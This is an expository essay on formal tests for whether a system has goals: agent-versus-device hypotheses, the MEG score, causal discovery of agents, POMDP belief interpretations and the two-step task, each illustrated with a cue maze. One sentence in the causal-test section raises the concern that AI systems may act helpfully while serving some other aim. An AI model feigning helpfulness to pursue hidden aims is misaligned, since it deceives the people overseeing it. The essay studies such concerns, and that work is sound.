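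The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations of a person to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. Dennett thinks this makes the problem look too easy, because the two scales never disagree about whether a pond will freeze, while two interpretations of a person can lead to different predictions. Suppose Brown and Jones interpret a woman called Ella differently, and each treats some of her behaviour as noise. They may disagree about whether she will order the steak or the lobster, or about matters of life and death. Sometimes Brown is right and sometimes Jones is, with no pattern that would help either improve. In Dennett's view, there may then be no deeper fact about which of them has described her real beliefs, and an observer chooses between the interpretations on practical grounds.

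Even this wouldn't make all interpretations equally good. Brown and Jones could both get rich by betting on what Ella will do, whereas Dennett remarks that nobody has got rich by betting on astrology, only by selling it. We can also reject an interpretation if its defenders have to keep inventing strange beliefs for Ella to explain away their failed predictions.

Ella is imaginary, and her case works only if the two interpretations are about equally short and equally successful, and nobody can find a better one by combining them. Dennett was unimpressed by Block's machine because it was only logically possible, so he should give us some reason to think that there are people like Ella. Brown and Jones also broadly agree about what she believes and wants, and their disagreements don't cast doubt on what they agree about. Dennett accepts that more detail about what was happening inside her might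 settle some of their bets in advance, but he points out that anyone who used such detail would no longer be predicting Ella from her beliefs and desires.

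## How do behavioural and causal tests for goals depend on the chosen variables?

Brown and Jones could compare their interpretations of Ella by counting the bets each wins. Computer scientists have turned this idea into formal tests for goals. Two of the tests below measure how well a goal predicts what a system does, and a third checks whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. An observer must choose a list of variables before using any of these tests, and in the cue maze this choice can reverse the result.

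### Agent or device?

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two kinds of hypothesis about a system. A *device* hypothesis is a rule that maps the system's inputs directly to its outputs. An *agent* hypothesis names a utility function and predicts that the system will mostly choose actions that maximise it. A falling stone is easier to predict as a device, because the hypothesis that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat the room if it is too cold" and "keep the room warm" are about equally simple. A system can count as an agent even if it has no memory: the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo only reacts to its input, but "it wants to win" is much shorter than a list of the network's weights.

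Let $x$ be everything the system has received and $y$ everything it has done. Each device rule $d$ has a prior weight $w_d$, and each utility function $u$ has a prior weight $w_u$. The two kinds of hypothesis then predict the outputs with probabilities

$$M_d(y \mid x) = \sum_d w_d\, d(y \mid x), \qquad M_g(y \mid x) = \sum_u w_u\, \pi_u(y \mid x),$$

where $\pi_u$ is the policy of an approximately rational agent with utility function $u$. If both kinds are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

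$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_g(y \mid x) + M_d(y \mid x)}.$$

In the general theory, device rules, utility functions and policies can all depend on the whole history. The candidate hypotheses therefore include trivial goals, and only their low prior weights count against them. A hypothesis whose description takes $\ell$ bits has weight $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves the weight.

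This prior alone doesn't separate agents from devices very well. If we add a planning program to the description of a goal, we get a device rule that makes the same choices. The planning program has a fixed length, so the agent hypotheses can never beat the device hypotheses by more than a fixed factor, however long we watch. Orseau and colleagues therefore also consider a prior that penalises long computations, which makes devices that plan less likely. But this prior doesn't penalise the planning in agent hypotheses, so now everything might look like an agent. To correct for this, they suggest lowering the weight of a utility function to $2^{-2\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its description length in bits. If we ignore computing time, an agent hypothesis that predicts as well as a device rule then wins only if its goal takes less than half as many bits to describe as the rule. An agent hypothesis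 with a trivial goal will usually lose, because the goal contains a description of the device.

The experiments used much simpler hypotheses. A triangle moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. There were four possible goals, one for each balloon, and an agent was assumed to choose a best action with probability $1-\varepsilon$, averaged over all values of $\varepsilon$. The devices were tables of reactions to the triangle's last move and the kind of cell in front of it.

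When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the probability that it was a device was almost 1. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, its moves were about 940 times as likely under the agent hypotheses as under the device hypotheses. It also counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. When it headed for one balloon and then changed course for another, the device hypotheses fit its moves better until Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals.

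A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device. The list of possible goals did not include avoiding walls, though the triangle's behaviour could be described that way. After 100 random moves, the probability of a device was 0.92, although a prediction that all four directions were equally likely would have fitted the moves better than either kind of hypothesis. A high probability for one kind of hypothesis therefore shows only that it did better than the other kind at predicting the moves.

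The two kinds of hypothesis also used different states. The goals depended on the triangle's position in the grid, which the device tables could not use. Some of the evidence for goals may therefore have been evidence that the triangle's position mattered.

We can see how much this choice matters by applying the same formulas to 16 runs through the cue maze, eight with each cue. We count only the turns, let food be the only goal, and assume that an agent would remember the cue. If $k$ of the 16 turns are the best ones for finding food, the agent hypothesis gives them probability $1/\big(17\binom{16}{k}\big)$. This is $1/17$ for the seeker and $1/(17 \times 12{,}870)$ for the left-turner. A device table gives each situation with $l$ left turns and $r$ right turns the probability $l!\,r!/(l+r+1)!$, and multiplies these together. The odds then depend on what the table can respond to:

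| Input to the device table | Seeker | Left-turner |
|---|---|---|
| Junction only | 12,870 to 1 for agent | 12,870 to 1 for device |
| Junction and cue | 4.8 to 1 for agent | 2,700 to 1 for device |
| Cue and two irrelevant lights | 386 to 1 for agent | 33 to 1 for device |
| Everything since the first run | 3,855 to 1 for agent | 3.3 to 1 for device |

Adding the cue removes most of the evidence that the seeker is an agent, because a table can now contain the rule "follow the cue". Adding more history brings the evidence back. The table must learn a separate response to each situation, and each situation now occurs less often. By the last row no situation occurs twice, so the table predicts no better than chance. A prior that favours short descriptions would prevent this, because "follow the cue and ignore the rest" is a short rule.

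The choice of variables can even change whether the left-turner comes out as more likely than not to be an agent. If "end in the left arm" is also on the list of goals, with the same weight as food, the probability that the left-turner is an agent is about one third when the table includes only the junction. It rises to 0.70 when the table also includes the cue, which the left-turner ignores.

The formula for agents is also wrong in the maze when the agent can't remember the cue, which makes both turns equally good for finding food. The formula gives each turn a probability of $(1-\varepsilon)/2$, and these add up to less than 1. Over 16 runs, this wrongly penalises the agent hypothesis by a factor of 17. In such cases, the formula should assign each turn a probability of ½.

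### Measuring how well a goal predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define MEG, which gives a score instead of a probability. The observer first draws a causal diagram, in which arrows lead from causes to their effects, and chooses a decision $D$ with inputs $\mathrm{Pa}_D$. To find out what a utility function $U$ predicts, the observer considers every level of expected utility that some policy can attain. For each level, the prediction is the most random policy that attains exactly that level. This policy assumes nothing about the agent except its goal and how well it achieves it. MEG is the advantage of the best such policy $\hat\pi$ over guessing at random:

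$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\hat\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_D \Big(\ln \hat\pi(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \ln \tfrac{1}{|D|}\Big)\Big],$$

where $|D|$ is the number of options. With a single decision, the candidates have the form

$$\hat\pi(d \mid s) \propto e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d,\, s]}.$$

The number $\beta$ represents the agent's rationality. When $\beta$ is 0, the agent chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows, it chooses the best option more reliably.

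Suppose a mouse can see whether some cheese is on its left or its right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives a probability of 0.8 to the mouse going towards the cheese, so the average log probability is $0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 \approx -0.50$. Random guessing gives $\ln\tfrac12 \approx -0.69$, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

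The score lies between 0 and $\sum_D \ln |D|$. It is 0 for an agent that chooses at random and reaches the maximum for a uniquely best policy. A uniquely worst policy also gets the maximum, because $\beta$ can be negative. MEG therefore can't distinguish an agent that wants food from one that hates it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give a negative score to any policy that does worse than chance. That would settle the question by convention, since an agent might be trying to avoid the food and failing, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed.

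An agent always scores 0 for something it cannot affect, because all policies then attain the same utility and the only prediction is the most random policy. The score is also 0 if the agent's choice has effects but none of them matters to the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that will end up in a black hole whichever way it goes, so random movement looks like optimal movement. A score of 0 is reasonable here because the mouse's movements give no evidence about whether it wants to be in the black hole.

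If we don't know the goal, we can choose a set of *target* variables and use whichever utility function over them gives the highest score. These are the scores in the cue maze, counting only the turn:

| Input to the decision | Target | Seeker | Left-turner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction only | Food | 0 | 0 |
| Junction and cue | Food | 0.69 | 0 |
| Junction and cue | Own turn | 0 | 0.69 |
| Junction and cue | Food and cue together | 0.69 | 0.69 |

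When the junction is the only input, the goal of finding food is again no help in predicting the turn. The diagram with this single input is accurate for the left-turner but not for the seeker. The food's location determines the cue, which determines the seeker's turn, so the diagram leaves out a common cause of the turn and the food. The seeker always finds the food, which no policy based only on the junction can do.

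Once we include the cue, following it is the only optimal policy for finding food, so the seeker gets the maximum score. The left-turner follows the cue on half of its runs, so the goal of finding food still predicts its turns no better than chance. If we test instead for a goal about the turn alone, the left-turner gets the maximum score because it always turns left. The seeker scores 0 on this test because a utility function over the turn alone has to favour the same side after both cues.

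In the last row, the left-turner again has a trivial goal. An agent that finds food after a left cue, or misses it after a right cue, must have turned left. A utility function over food and cue can reward exactly these two outcomes, which makes always turning left the only optimal policy.

Adding history to the input can also lower a score. Suppose the food is on the left in 80% of runs. If the junction is the only input, always turning left is the best way to find food, so the left-turner scores 0.69. The seeker turns left only 80% of the time and scores 0.19. Adding the cue as an input swaps the two scores, because the left-turner now looks like an agent that could have followed the cue but did so in only 80% of runs.

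MacDermott and colleagues warn that MEG depends heavily on the choice of variables. They say that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for its own actions, so measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text would not be very informative. The seeker's score of 0 for its own turn shows that a deterministic policy is guaranteed the maximum only if the target also includes the inputs the policy responds to. MacDermott and colleagues propose avoiding trivial goals by leaving the system's actions out of the target. The last row of the table shows that this isn't always enough, because other variables may reveal the actions.

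We also can't simply exclude the agent's inputs from the target because, as they point out, we can fully recognise an agent that follows instructions only if the target includes the instruction. Suppose a robot fetches whichever of two cups we ask for, and we ask for each equally often. It scores 0 if the target is the cup it brings and 0.69 if the target also includes our request. But a robot that always brings the red cup also scores 0.69 when the target includes both the cup and the request.

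### Goals on the way to other goals

An agent that pursues a distant goal usually has to bring about something else first. MacDermott and colleagues prove that such intermediate steps can look like goals in their own right, and they call them *pseudo-terminal goals*. Suppose that a set of variables $S$ blocks every path in the diagram through which a decision $D$ could be connected with a target $T$. Then

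$$\mathrm{MEG}_T(D) \le \mathrm{MEG}_S(D).$$

To prove this, take any utility function $U_T$ over the target and give each value of $S$ the utility that we can expect to follow from it:

$$U_S(s) = \sum_t P(t \mid s)\, U_T(t).$$

Because $S$ blocks every path, $P(t \mid s)$ is the same for all policies. Each policy therefore has the same expected utility under both functions, and anything we can predict from a goal over $T$ we can also predict from a goal over $S$. An agent that is goal-directed towards next week's state of the world must be at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's, so we can look for evidence of the goal without waiting until next week.

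This works only if tomorrow's state contains enough information. In the maze, the arm the agent enters lies between its turn and the food, but the seeker scores 0 for the arm and 0.69 for the food. The theorem doesn't apply because the food's location and the cue connect the turn with the food by another path. Including both the arm and the food's location in $S$ blocks this path, and the seeker then scores 0.69 for $S$ too.

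MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner without stepping on the cliff along the top row, while a wind sometimes pushes it upwards. It gets a reward of 10 at the goal, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. They calculated one MEG score for this reward and another for the best utility function over states that a small neural network could find. When they increased the share of random actions from 10% to 50%, the score for the true reward fell from 2.4 to 0.2, and the score for the network's function from 26.1 to 2.9.

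In a second experiment, they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and measured policies optimal for each version. The score for the true reward fell from 37.8 with one square to 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. A larger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. The network's function scored between 32 and 36 throughout. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts this better than the true reward does. The highest-scoring goal was therefore narrower than the one the policy was optimal for.

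The search can also miss the best function. With a goal of one square, the network's function scored 34.3, less than the true reward.

### What if its actions had different effects?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit meets this definition, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to prices. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues object that a test like that of Orseau and colleagues may count the rock as an agent, because the test is based only on what a system actually does.

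The formal version uses two kinds of variable. *Object-level variables* describe what happens on a particular run, such as which way a mouse goes and whether it gets the cheese. Each object-level variable has a *mechanism variable*, which describes how that object-level variable depends on its causes.

In their example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so it slides the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right in 90% of runs. The mechanisms are the mouse's decision rule, the chance of slipping and the chance that the cheese is on the right. If we interfere with a single run, the mouse has no opportunity to adjust its rule. If we instead change a mechanism, by putting the cheese on the left in 90% of all runs, and give the mouse time to learn, a mouse that wants cheese will start going left.

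To discover agents, the observer changes one variable at a time, holds all the others fixed, and draws an arrow to any variable that responds. Some of these arrows connect mechanisms. An arrow from the mechanism of $W$ to the mechanism of $V$ is *terminal* if it passes two checks:

1. The arrow remains when we cut off everything that $W$ affects. This shows that the system doesn't care about $W$ only as a means to something else.
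2. The arrow disappears when we cut off everything that $V$ affects. This shows that $V$ was responding because of its consequences.

If the arrow passes both checks, $V$ is a decision and $W$ is part of the utility it serves. The mouse's position fails the first check because the mouse stops adjusting its rule to the ice if its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the correct diagram under five assumptions. These require, among other things, that agents respond optimally to every change and that the observer can make a variable depend on its causes in any way at all. Such conditions are hard to meet in an experiment on a real system.

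To apply the test to the maze, we can move the food to the arm opposite the cue and let the machines practise. A seeker that learns will start turning away from the cue, so it is an agent. A left-turner with a jammed wheel will keep turning left, so it isn't one. A seeker with a fixed rule isn't one either, although it found the food just as well before we moved it. The other two tests would give both seekers the same result if applied to a record of the original runs. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises a similar concern about AI systems, which may behave helpfully because this serves some other aim.

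This test also rejects trivial goals. Suppose we add a device that records each cue and turn. The left-turner perfectly achieves the goal of filling the record with left turns. But if we make the device write "right" for every left turn, the left-turner behaves as before, so it isn't responding to what the record will contain. However, the test will miss a system that values a movement for its own sake, because none of the movement's effects matter to it.

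Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, build on this approach but let the observer propose the utility function. They point out that anything then counts as an agent, because every response is optimal under a utility function that rates all outcomes equally. They call an agent non-trivial if it changes its policy in at least some circumstances. This rules out the jammed left-turner, but not a machine whose steering rusts in damp mazes and makes it turn right. That machine changes its policy, and both policies are optimal under the same utility function. Kenton and colleagues' second check does rule it out, because the steering would rust even if the turns had no effects.

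### Which variables, and how much detail?

Kenton and colleagues give an example of how the choice of variables can change which ones count as decisions and goals. Suppose a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, someone builds the thermometer, and its readings are either correct or not. If the diagram includes all three variables, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are the goal. If we leave out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If we leave out the readings instead, the thermometer becomes the designer's goal.

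Leaving the food out of the maze diagram has a similar effect. If we swap the passages so that turning left leads to the right arm, a seeker that learns will change its rule. The arm it enters will then count as its goal, even though that arm differs between runs.

The goals attributed to a system also depend on how detailed the causal diagram is. In a common design for learning systems, an *actor* chooses actions and a *critic* predicts how much reward they will bring. A detailed diagram shows these as two agents. The actor's goal is to choose actions with high predicted rewards, the critic's is to predict accurately, and neither has the goal of getting reward. A coarser diagram that omits the critic shows one agent, whose goal is reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both diagrams accurate, and Jørgensen and colleagues give a formal reason. Roughly, a coarse model is a valid summary of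 a detailed one if corresponding changes to the two models have corresponding effects. The two goal attributions differ but are compatible, because a definite rule connects them.

### Does training count?

If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would still switch it on in the cold, so the thermostat is not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, in most reinforcement learning, a trained policy that no longer learns usually isn't an agent, but the training process that produced it is. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that creates them.

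Including the training process among the variables extends the agent's boundary into its past. Suppose two machines always turn left, one because engineers trained it in a maze where the food was always on the left, and the other because its wheel is jammed. Training the first machine with food on the right would have made it turn right, so together with its training it counts as an agent that seeks food. The second doesn't, although both machines now make the same movements in every maze.

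The boundary we should use depends on what we want to predict. If engineers are about to retrain the machine in a new maze, it helps to know that the training selects for finding food. If they have finished training it and are about to deploy it, they need to know how the machine itself will respond. Someone who ascribed the training's goal to the finished left-turner would wrongly expect it to look for food on the right.

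A similar choice arises for a machine that is still learning. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a program that repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards. Its rule for the second choice depends on what happened after the first. They remove the first choice and its result from the diagram and draw an arrow directly from the mechanism that produces rewards to the program's rule. This arrow stands for everything the program learned.

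If we instead make the whole learning history an input to the decision, the program's rule stays the same however we change the rewards. The arrow between the mechanisms then disappears, so the procedure finds no agent, even though the program behaves exactly as before.

MacDermott and colleagues make a closely related criticism. In their example, the mouse sees where the cheese is before it moves. The procedure finds an agent if we treat the cheese's location as a mechanism that the mouse's rule responds to, but not if we treat it as an ordinary observation. They object that these are essentially the same causal model, and that Kenton and colleagues don't define what makes a variable a mechanism. MEG gives the mouse the same score either way, though we still have to choose the decision and target variables.

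The table sets out what an observer has to supply for each test and how adding histories affects the result.

| Test | What the observer supplies | Histories added to the decision's input | Histories added to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent or device | Possible goals, possible device rules and their prior weights | Device rules may explain more, but tables that treat every history separately predict badly | Trivial goals become available, and only their low prior weights count against them |
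| MEG | A causal model or the ability to try out policies, plus decision and target variables | The score can rise or fall, depending on whether the agent uses the information | The score never falls, and a deterministic policy gets the maximum if the target reveals both its inputs and its actions |
| Causal discovery | The variables, a division into mechanisms and object-level variables, and experiments that change each one | Learning can become part of a fixed rule, so that the agent disappears | Trivial goals don't make a system an agent unless it responds to changes in how its actions affect the record |

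## Can a system's internal state settle whether it has a goal?

We can check whether a system's internal state changes as an agent's beliefs should, as well as how well a goal predicts what the system does. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, use the internal check to define an agent. An observer attributes a belief to each internal state. If the beliefs change according to Bayes' rule, and the system always takes the best action given its current belief, the system together with this interpretation counts as an agent. The observer has to know exactly how the system works inside, which Biehl and Virgo admit is a strong assumption.

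### Attributing beliefs to a machine's states

The definition applies to *stochastic Moore machines*. Such a machine has a set of internal states, and its output $\omega(m)$ depends only on its current state $m$. When it receives an input $i$, it moves to a new state $m'$ with probability $\mu(m' \mid i, m)$.

The observer supplies a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), with rewards and a model of how actions affect the environment's hidden states and the machine's inputs. The observer also supplies an *interpretation map* $\psi$, which assigns each machine state $m$ a probability distribution over the hidden states. Whenever the machine can move from $m$ to $m'$ on input $i$, $\psi(m')$ must be the result of updating $\psi(m)$ by Bayes' rule, given the action $\omega(m)$ and the input $i$.

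The machine's output also has to be the action that the POMDP's optimal policy gives for that belief:

$$\omega(m) = \pi^*(\psi(m)).$$

The updating rule doesn't apply to inputs with probability 0 under the model, because Bayes' rule is undefined for them. The hidden states and rewards don't have to exist outside the interpretation, and the machine never observes the rewards.

To try this in the cue maze, suppose that after each turn the experimenters carry the machine back to the door and hide the food again at random. A seeker then needs only five internal states:

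| Machine state | Output | Belief we attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Door | Forward | At the door; food left or right with probability ½ each |
| Corridor after left cue | Forward | In the corridor; food on the left |
| Corridor after right cue | Forward | In the corridor; food on the right |
| Junction after left cue | Left | At the junction; food on the left |
| Junction after right cue | Right | At the junction; food on the right |

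Let the reward be 1 for turning towards the food and 0 for everything else, with a discount factor below 1. The left cue raises the probability of food on the left from ½ to 1, and the machine moves to a state that stands for exactly this belief. Because delay makes the reward worth less, it is best to walk forward until the junction and then turn towards the food.

The interpretation works only for some models of the corridor. If the model has fifty separate cells, the machine's state just after the left cue has to stand for the belief that it is in the first cell. One step later, Bayes' rule requires the belief that it is in the second cell, but the machine is still in the same state. The problem disappears if the model treats the corridor as a single place that has the same probability of ending after each step. This model is wrong about the maze, but Biehl and Virgo require only that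 beliefs be consistent.

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) use a looser kind of belief that works with the real corridor. A belief is the set of situations the agent considers possible, and the agent may forget information by moving to a larger set. The seeker can then believe that the food is on the left and that it is somewhere in cells 1 to 50. Another step rules out cell 1, and the seeker forgets this.

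The left-turner is in the same corridor state after either cue, so that state would have to represent both certainty that the food is on the left and certainty that it is on the right. We therefore can't attribute the seeker's beliefs to the left-turner. On a run with a left cue, the two machines move identically, but their internal states differ.

Biehl and Virgo's example comes from a 1978 paper by Sondik. The machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, interpreted as the probability that a hidden state is 1 rather than 2. The machine chooses action 1 if the number is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. The published table lists the payoffs as rewards, but the machine's choices make sense only if the payoffs are costs, as the title of Sondik's paper suggests. Otherwise the machine would pass up a reward of 4 whenever the hidden state was certain to be 1.

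### Replacing the memory with a complete record

Now suppose we replace the seeker's five states with a complete record of everything it has seen and done. The machine is then never in the same state twice, but we can still recover the old interpretation if there is a map $g$ from records to the five old states that preserves updates and outputs. Let $x$ be a record, and write a tilde for the new machine. For updates without randomness, the requirements are

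$$g(\tilde\mu(i,x)) = \mu(i,g(x)), \qquad \tilde\omega(x) = \omega(g(x)).$$

In the maze, $g$ maps each record to its latest observation and latest cue. For example, it maps a record that ends with a right cue followed by three views of bare corridor to "corridor after right cue".

We can then interpret each record by applying the two maps in turn:

$$\tilde\psi(x) = \psi(g(x)).$$

To check the beliefs, suppose that input $i$ turns record $x$ into $x'$. After the same action, the same input would have taken the old machine from $g(x)$ to $g(x')$. Since the old machine's interpretation was consistent, $\psi(g(x'))$ is the Bayesian update of $\psi(g(x))$, so $\tilde\psi(x')$ is the update of $\tilde\psi(x)$. The actions are also optimal, because $\tilde\omega(x) = \omega(g(x)) = \pi^*(\psi(g(x))) = \pi^*(\tilde\psi(x))$. The attributed beliefs repeat even though no record occurs twice.

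Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, give an example of the same argument for beliefs alone. A small machine receives a series of +1s and −1s and stores only $k$, the number of +1s minus the number of −1s. We can interpret it as deciding between two biased coins, one of which gives +1 three quarters of the time and the other one quarter. If both coins are equally likely at first, the probability of the first should be

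$$\frac{3^k}{3^k+1}.$$

(The formula in the paper has the sign of $k$ reversed and an extra factor of 2.) A larger machine counts the +1s and the −1s separately. After seven +1s and five −1s, we can subtract the second count from the first, get $k=2$, and attribute to the larger machine the same belief of 9/10. *Unifilar Machines and the Adjoint Structure of Bayesian Filtering* (Virgo, 2023) uses maps between machines more generally to show when a program that stores only a few parameters is tracking the right probabilities.

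The argument holds only if the machine doesn't use the extra information. If the seeker used its record to turn the wrong way on every hundredth run, no map to the five-state machine would preserve its outputs.

### Why coarsening can destroy an interpretation

Merging states can make a consistent interpretation impossible. Suppose an observer can't distinguish the seeker's two corridor states and treats them as one. When the machine reaches the junction, it then seems to move at random to "junction after left cue" or "junction after right cue". But Bayes' rule gives only one new belief after the machine sees the junction, so both junction states must represent that belief. Since the machine turns left in one and right in the other, it can't be following an optimal policy that gives one action for each belief. If the observer merges the junction states too, the merged state has no definite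 output.

The updating rule leaves a loophole because it allows any belief after an input that the model considered impossible. An observer could suppose that the seeker believes the cue is meaningless and the corridor is endless. On reaching the junction, the seeker could then become certain, for no reason, that the food is on a particular side. This interpretation is formally consistent with a desire for food, but it requires the seeker to have considered the junction impossible on every run. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor mention that one could add conditions on what an agent believes after such an input, and this example is a good reason to do so.

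*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves that an agent with low average regret on suitable prediction tasks must have a memory that distinguishes the histories those tasks require it to distinguish. *Regret* is how much worse an agent does than it would with the best possible choices. If betting on the food's location were one of these tasks, a description that merged the seeker's corridor states would leave out a distinction that the machine must contain.

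### Why several interpretations remain

Inspecting the internal state can rule out some goal attributions. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor show that if a finite machine can move from any state to any other on every input, all its states must stand for the same belief. Under Biehl and Virgo's definition, such a machine solves a POMDP only if it takes the same action in every state. So a machine that moves to a random state after each input and acts differently in different states doesn't count as solving any POMDP.

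Most machines, however, allow many interpretations. The machine with separate counts can also be interpreted as estimating the bias of a coin, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If every bias is equally likely at first, then after seven +1s and five −1s the probability of another +1 is $8/14 \approx 0.57$. If the machine is instead deciding between the two biased coins, the probability is $0.9 \times 0.75 + 0.1 \times 0.25 = 0.70$. Both interpretations fit every change in its internal state, so inspecting the machine further cannot determine which prediction it makes.

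We have the same freedom when we assign goals. We interpreted the seeker as wanting food and believing that the cue shows where the food is. We could also say that it wants to avoid food and believes that the cue shows the empty arm. Its beliefs still follow Bayes' rule, and turning to the cued side is still its best action. Similarly, the left-turner may want food and believe that food is always on the left, or it may just want to be in the left arm.

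Trivial goals also remain possible. For any deterministic machine, we can suppose that the hidden state is a copy of the machine's own state, that inputs arrive at random regardless of its outputs, and that it gets a reward of 1 for each output it would produce anyway. Its state then always correctly identifies the hidden state, and it always gets the full reward. If its state is a complete record of its history, this becomes a trivial goal over whole histories.

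We could exclude the food-hating seeker by requiring the model to match the real maze, but a correct model isn't enough to make an interpretation interesting. Virgo and colleagues' good regulator theorem applies to systems that, from some set of starting points, always keep themselves and their environment in states the observer calls good. They prove that we can interpret every such system as having beliefs about its real environment. A doorstop qualifies, but it has only one state, so its beliefs never change. The left-turner also qualifies as a machine that finds food, if we consider only runs where the food is on the left.

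Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. They suggest that an interpretation is trivial if the beliefs it assigns don't depend on the agent's state in an interesting way. This criterion excludes the doorstop, but not the machine that has beliefs about a copy of itself, since those beliefs change at every step. Like Abel and colleagues, they let the observer choose the agent's boundary and goal.

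We can learn more about an agent's beliefs if it will pursue goals that we give it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that the policy of a sufficiently capable agent of this kind contains a model of its environment, which we can extract. Suppose we want to know how likely the agent thinks an action is to succeed. We give it a goal that it can reach in either of two ways:

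- make opening move A, then have at most $k$ successes in $n$ attempts;
- make opening move B, then have more than $k$ successes in $n$ attempts.

A good agent opens with A if it expects few successes and B if it expects many. As we raise $k$, its opening move switches from B to A at a value of $k/n$ close to the probability of success. The difference between that value and the true probability shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

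The original proof covered deterministic agents that see the whole state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that choose partly at random, provided they succeed more than half as often as the best possible agent. It also extends the proof to environments that agents can see only in part. These agents can respond to their whole history, so we can still extract their beliefs when that history is long. But we learn little about what an agent wants from this method, because we supply the goals.

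### Habits that look like plans

Psychologists usually have to infer an animal's internal state from its choices. They call behaviour goal-directed if the animal predicts what its actions will lead to, and habitual if it repeats actions that were rewarded before. The *two-step task* is meant to distinguish the two. A subject first chooses between actions A and B. A usually leads to place *a* and B to place *b*, but sometimes A leads to *b* and B to *a*. The subject may then find a reward, and each place's chance of having one changes over time.

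Suppose a subject chooses A, reaches *b* by a rare transition, and gets a reward. A simple habit would make the subject choose A again, since A came before the reward. A planner would switch to B, which usually leads to *b*. Researchers therefore check whether rewards make subjects repeat their choice after common transitions but change it after rare ones.

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated several strategies to test whether this pattern shows planning. In the original task, a planner did no better than a simple habit, and both earned a reward on about 56% of trials. Akam and colleagues thought that animals would need a better reason to plan, so they simplified the task. The common transition now occurred 80% of the time. One place gave a reward on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and these probabilities swapped every 50 trials. The planner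 now earned a reward on 64.9% of trials and the simple habit on 59.4%.

They then gave a habit a larger state, which included where the last trial had ended and whether it had brought a reward. This agent, which they call *reward-as-cue*, learned fixed responses:

| Last trial | Next choice |
|---|---|
| Reward in *a* | A |
| No reward in *a* | B |
| Reward in *b* | B |
| No reward in *b* | A |

The agent never predicts where an action will lead, but after a rare transition to *b* and a reward it switches to B, as a planner would. It also performs fairly well. When *a* is the better place, the agent chooses A 80% of the time, wherever the last trial ended. It reaches *a* on $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68\%$ of trials and gets a reward on about 61%, or slightly less if we include its mistakes after each swap.

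Another agent, *latent-state*, uses Bayes' rule to track which place is currently better and has a fixed response to each answer. It earned about as much as the planner. Under Biehl and Virgo's definition, a version of this agent without random choices would count as solving a POMDP, because its internal state stands for a belief and it acts optimally on that belief. A psychologist might still call it habitual, since it never works out the consequences of an action. Both descriptions can be true because an agent can have consistent beliefs without planning explicitly.

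In the simplified task, even an agent acting on a simple habit could produce the planner's pattern. The agent strongly prefers one action mostly when it has been doing well, and that action is then usually the correct one. Correct actions more often lead to a reward after a common transition or no reward after a rare one. The agent tends to repeat its choice after both outcomes because it already strongly preferred that action before the trial began. Akam and colleagues removed this false sign of planning by including in the analysis whether each choice had been correct.

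This correction doesn't distinguish habits with larger states from planning. Looking several trials back does distinguish the reward-as-cue agent from a planner, because only the last trial affects its choices, whereas the influence of earlier trials on a planner fades gradually. The latent-state agent shows the same gradual fading. Akam and colleagues could still tell it apart from a planner by fitting both models to the choices and comparing how well each model predicted them, but they had ten simulated sessions of 10,000 trials each. People in the original task usually do about 200 trials. They are also told how the task works, so Akam and colleagues doubt that such habits explain most of the earlier results with people. They think these habits are more likely after long training, which animals usually get.

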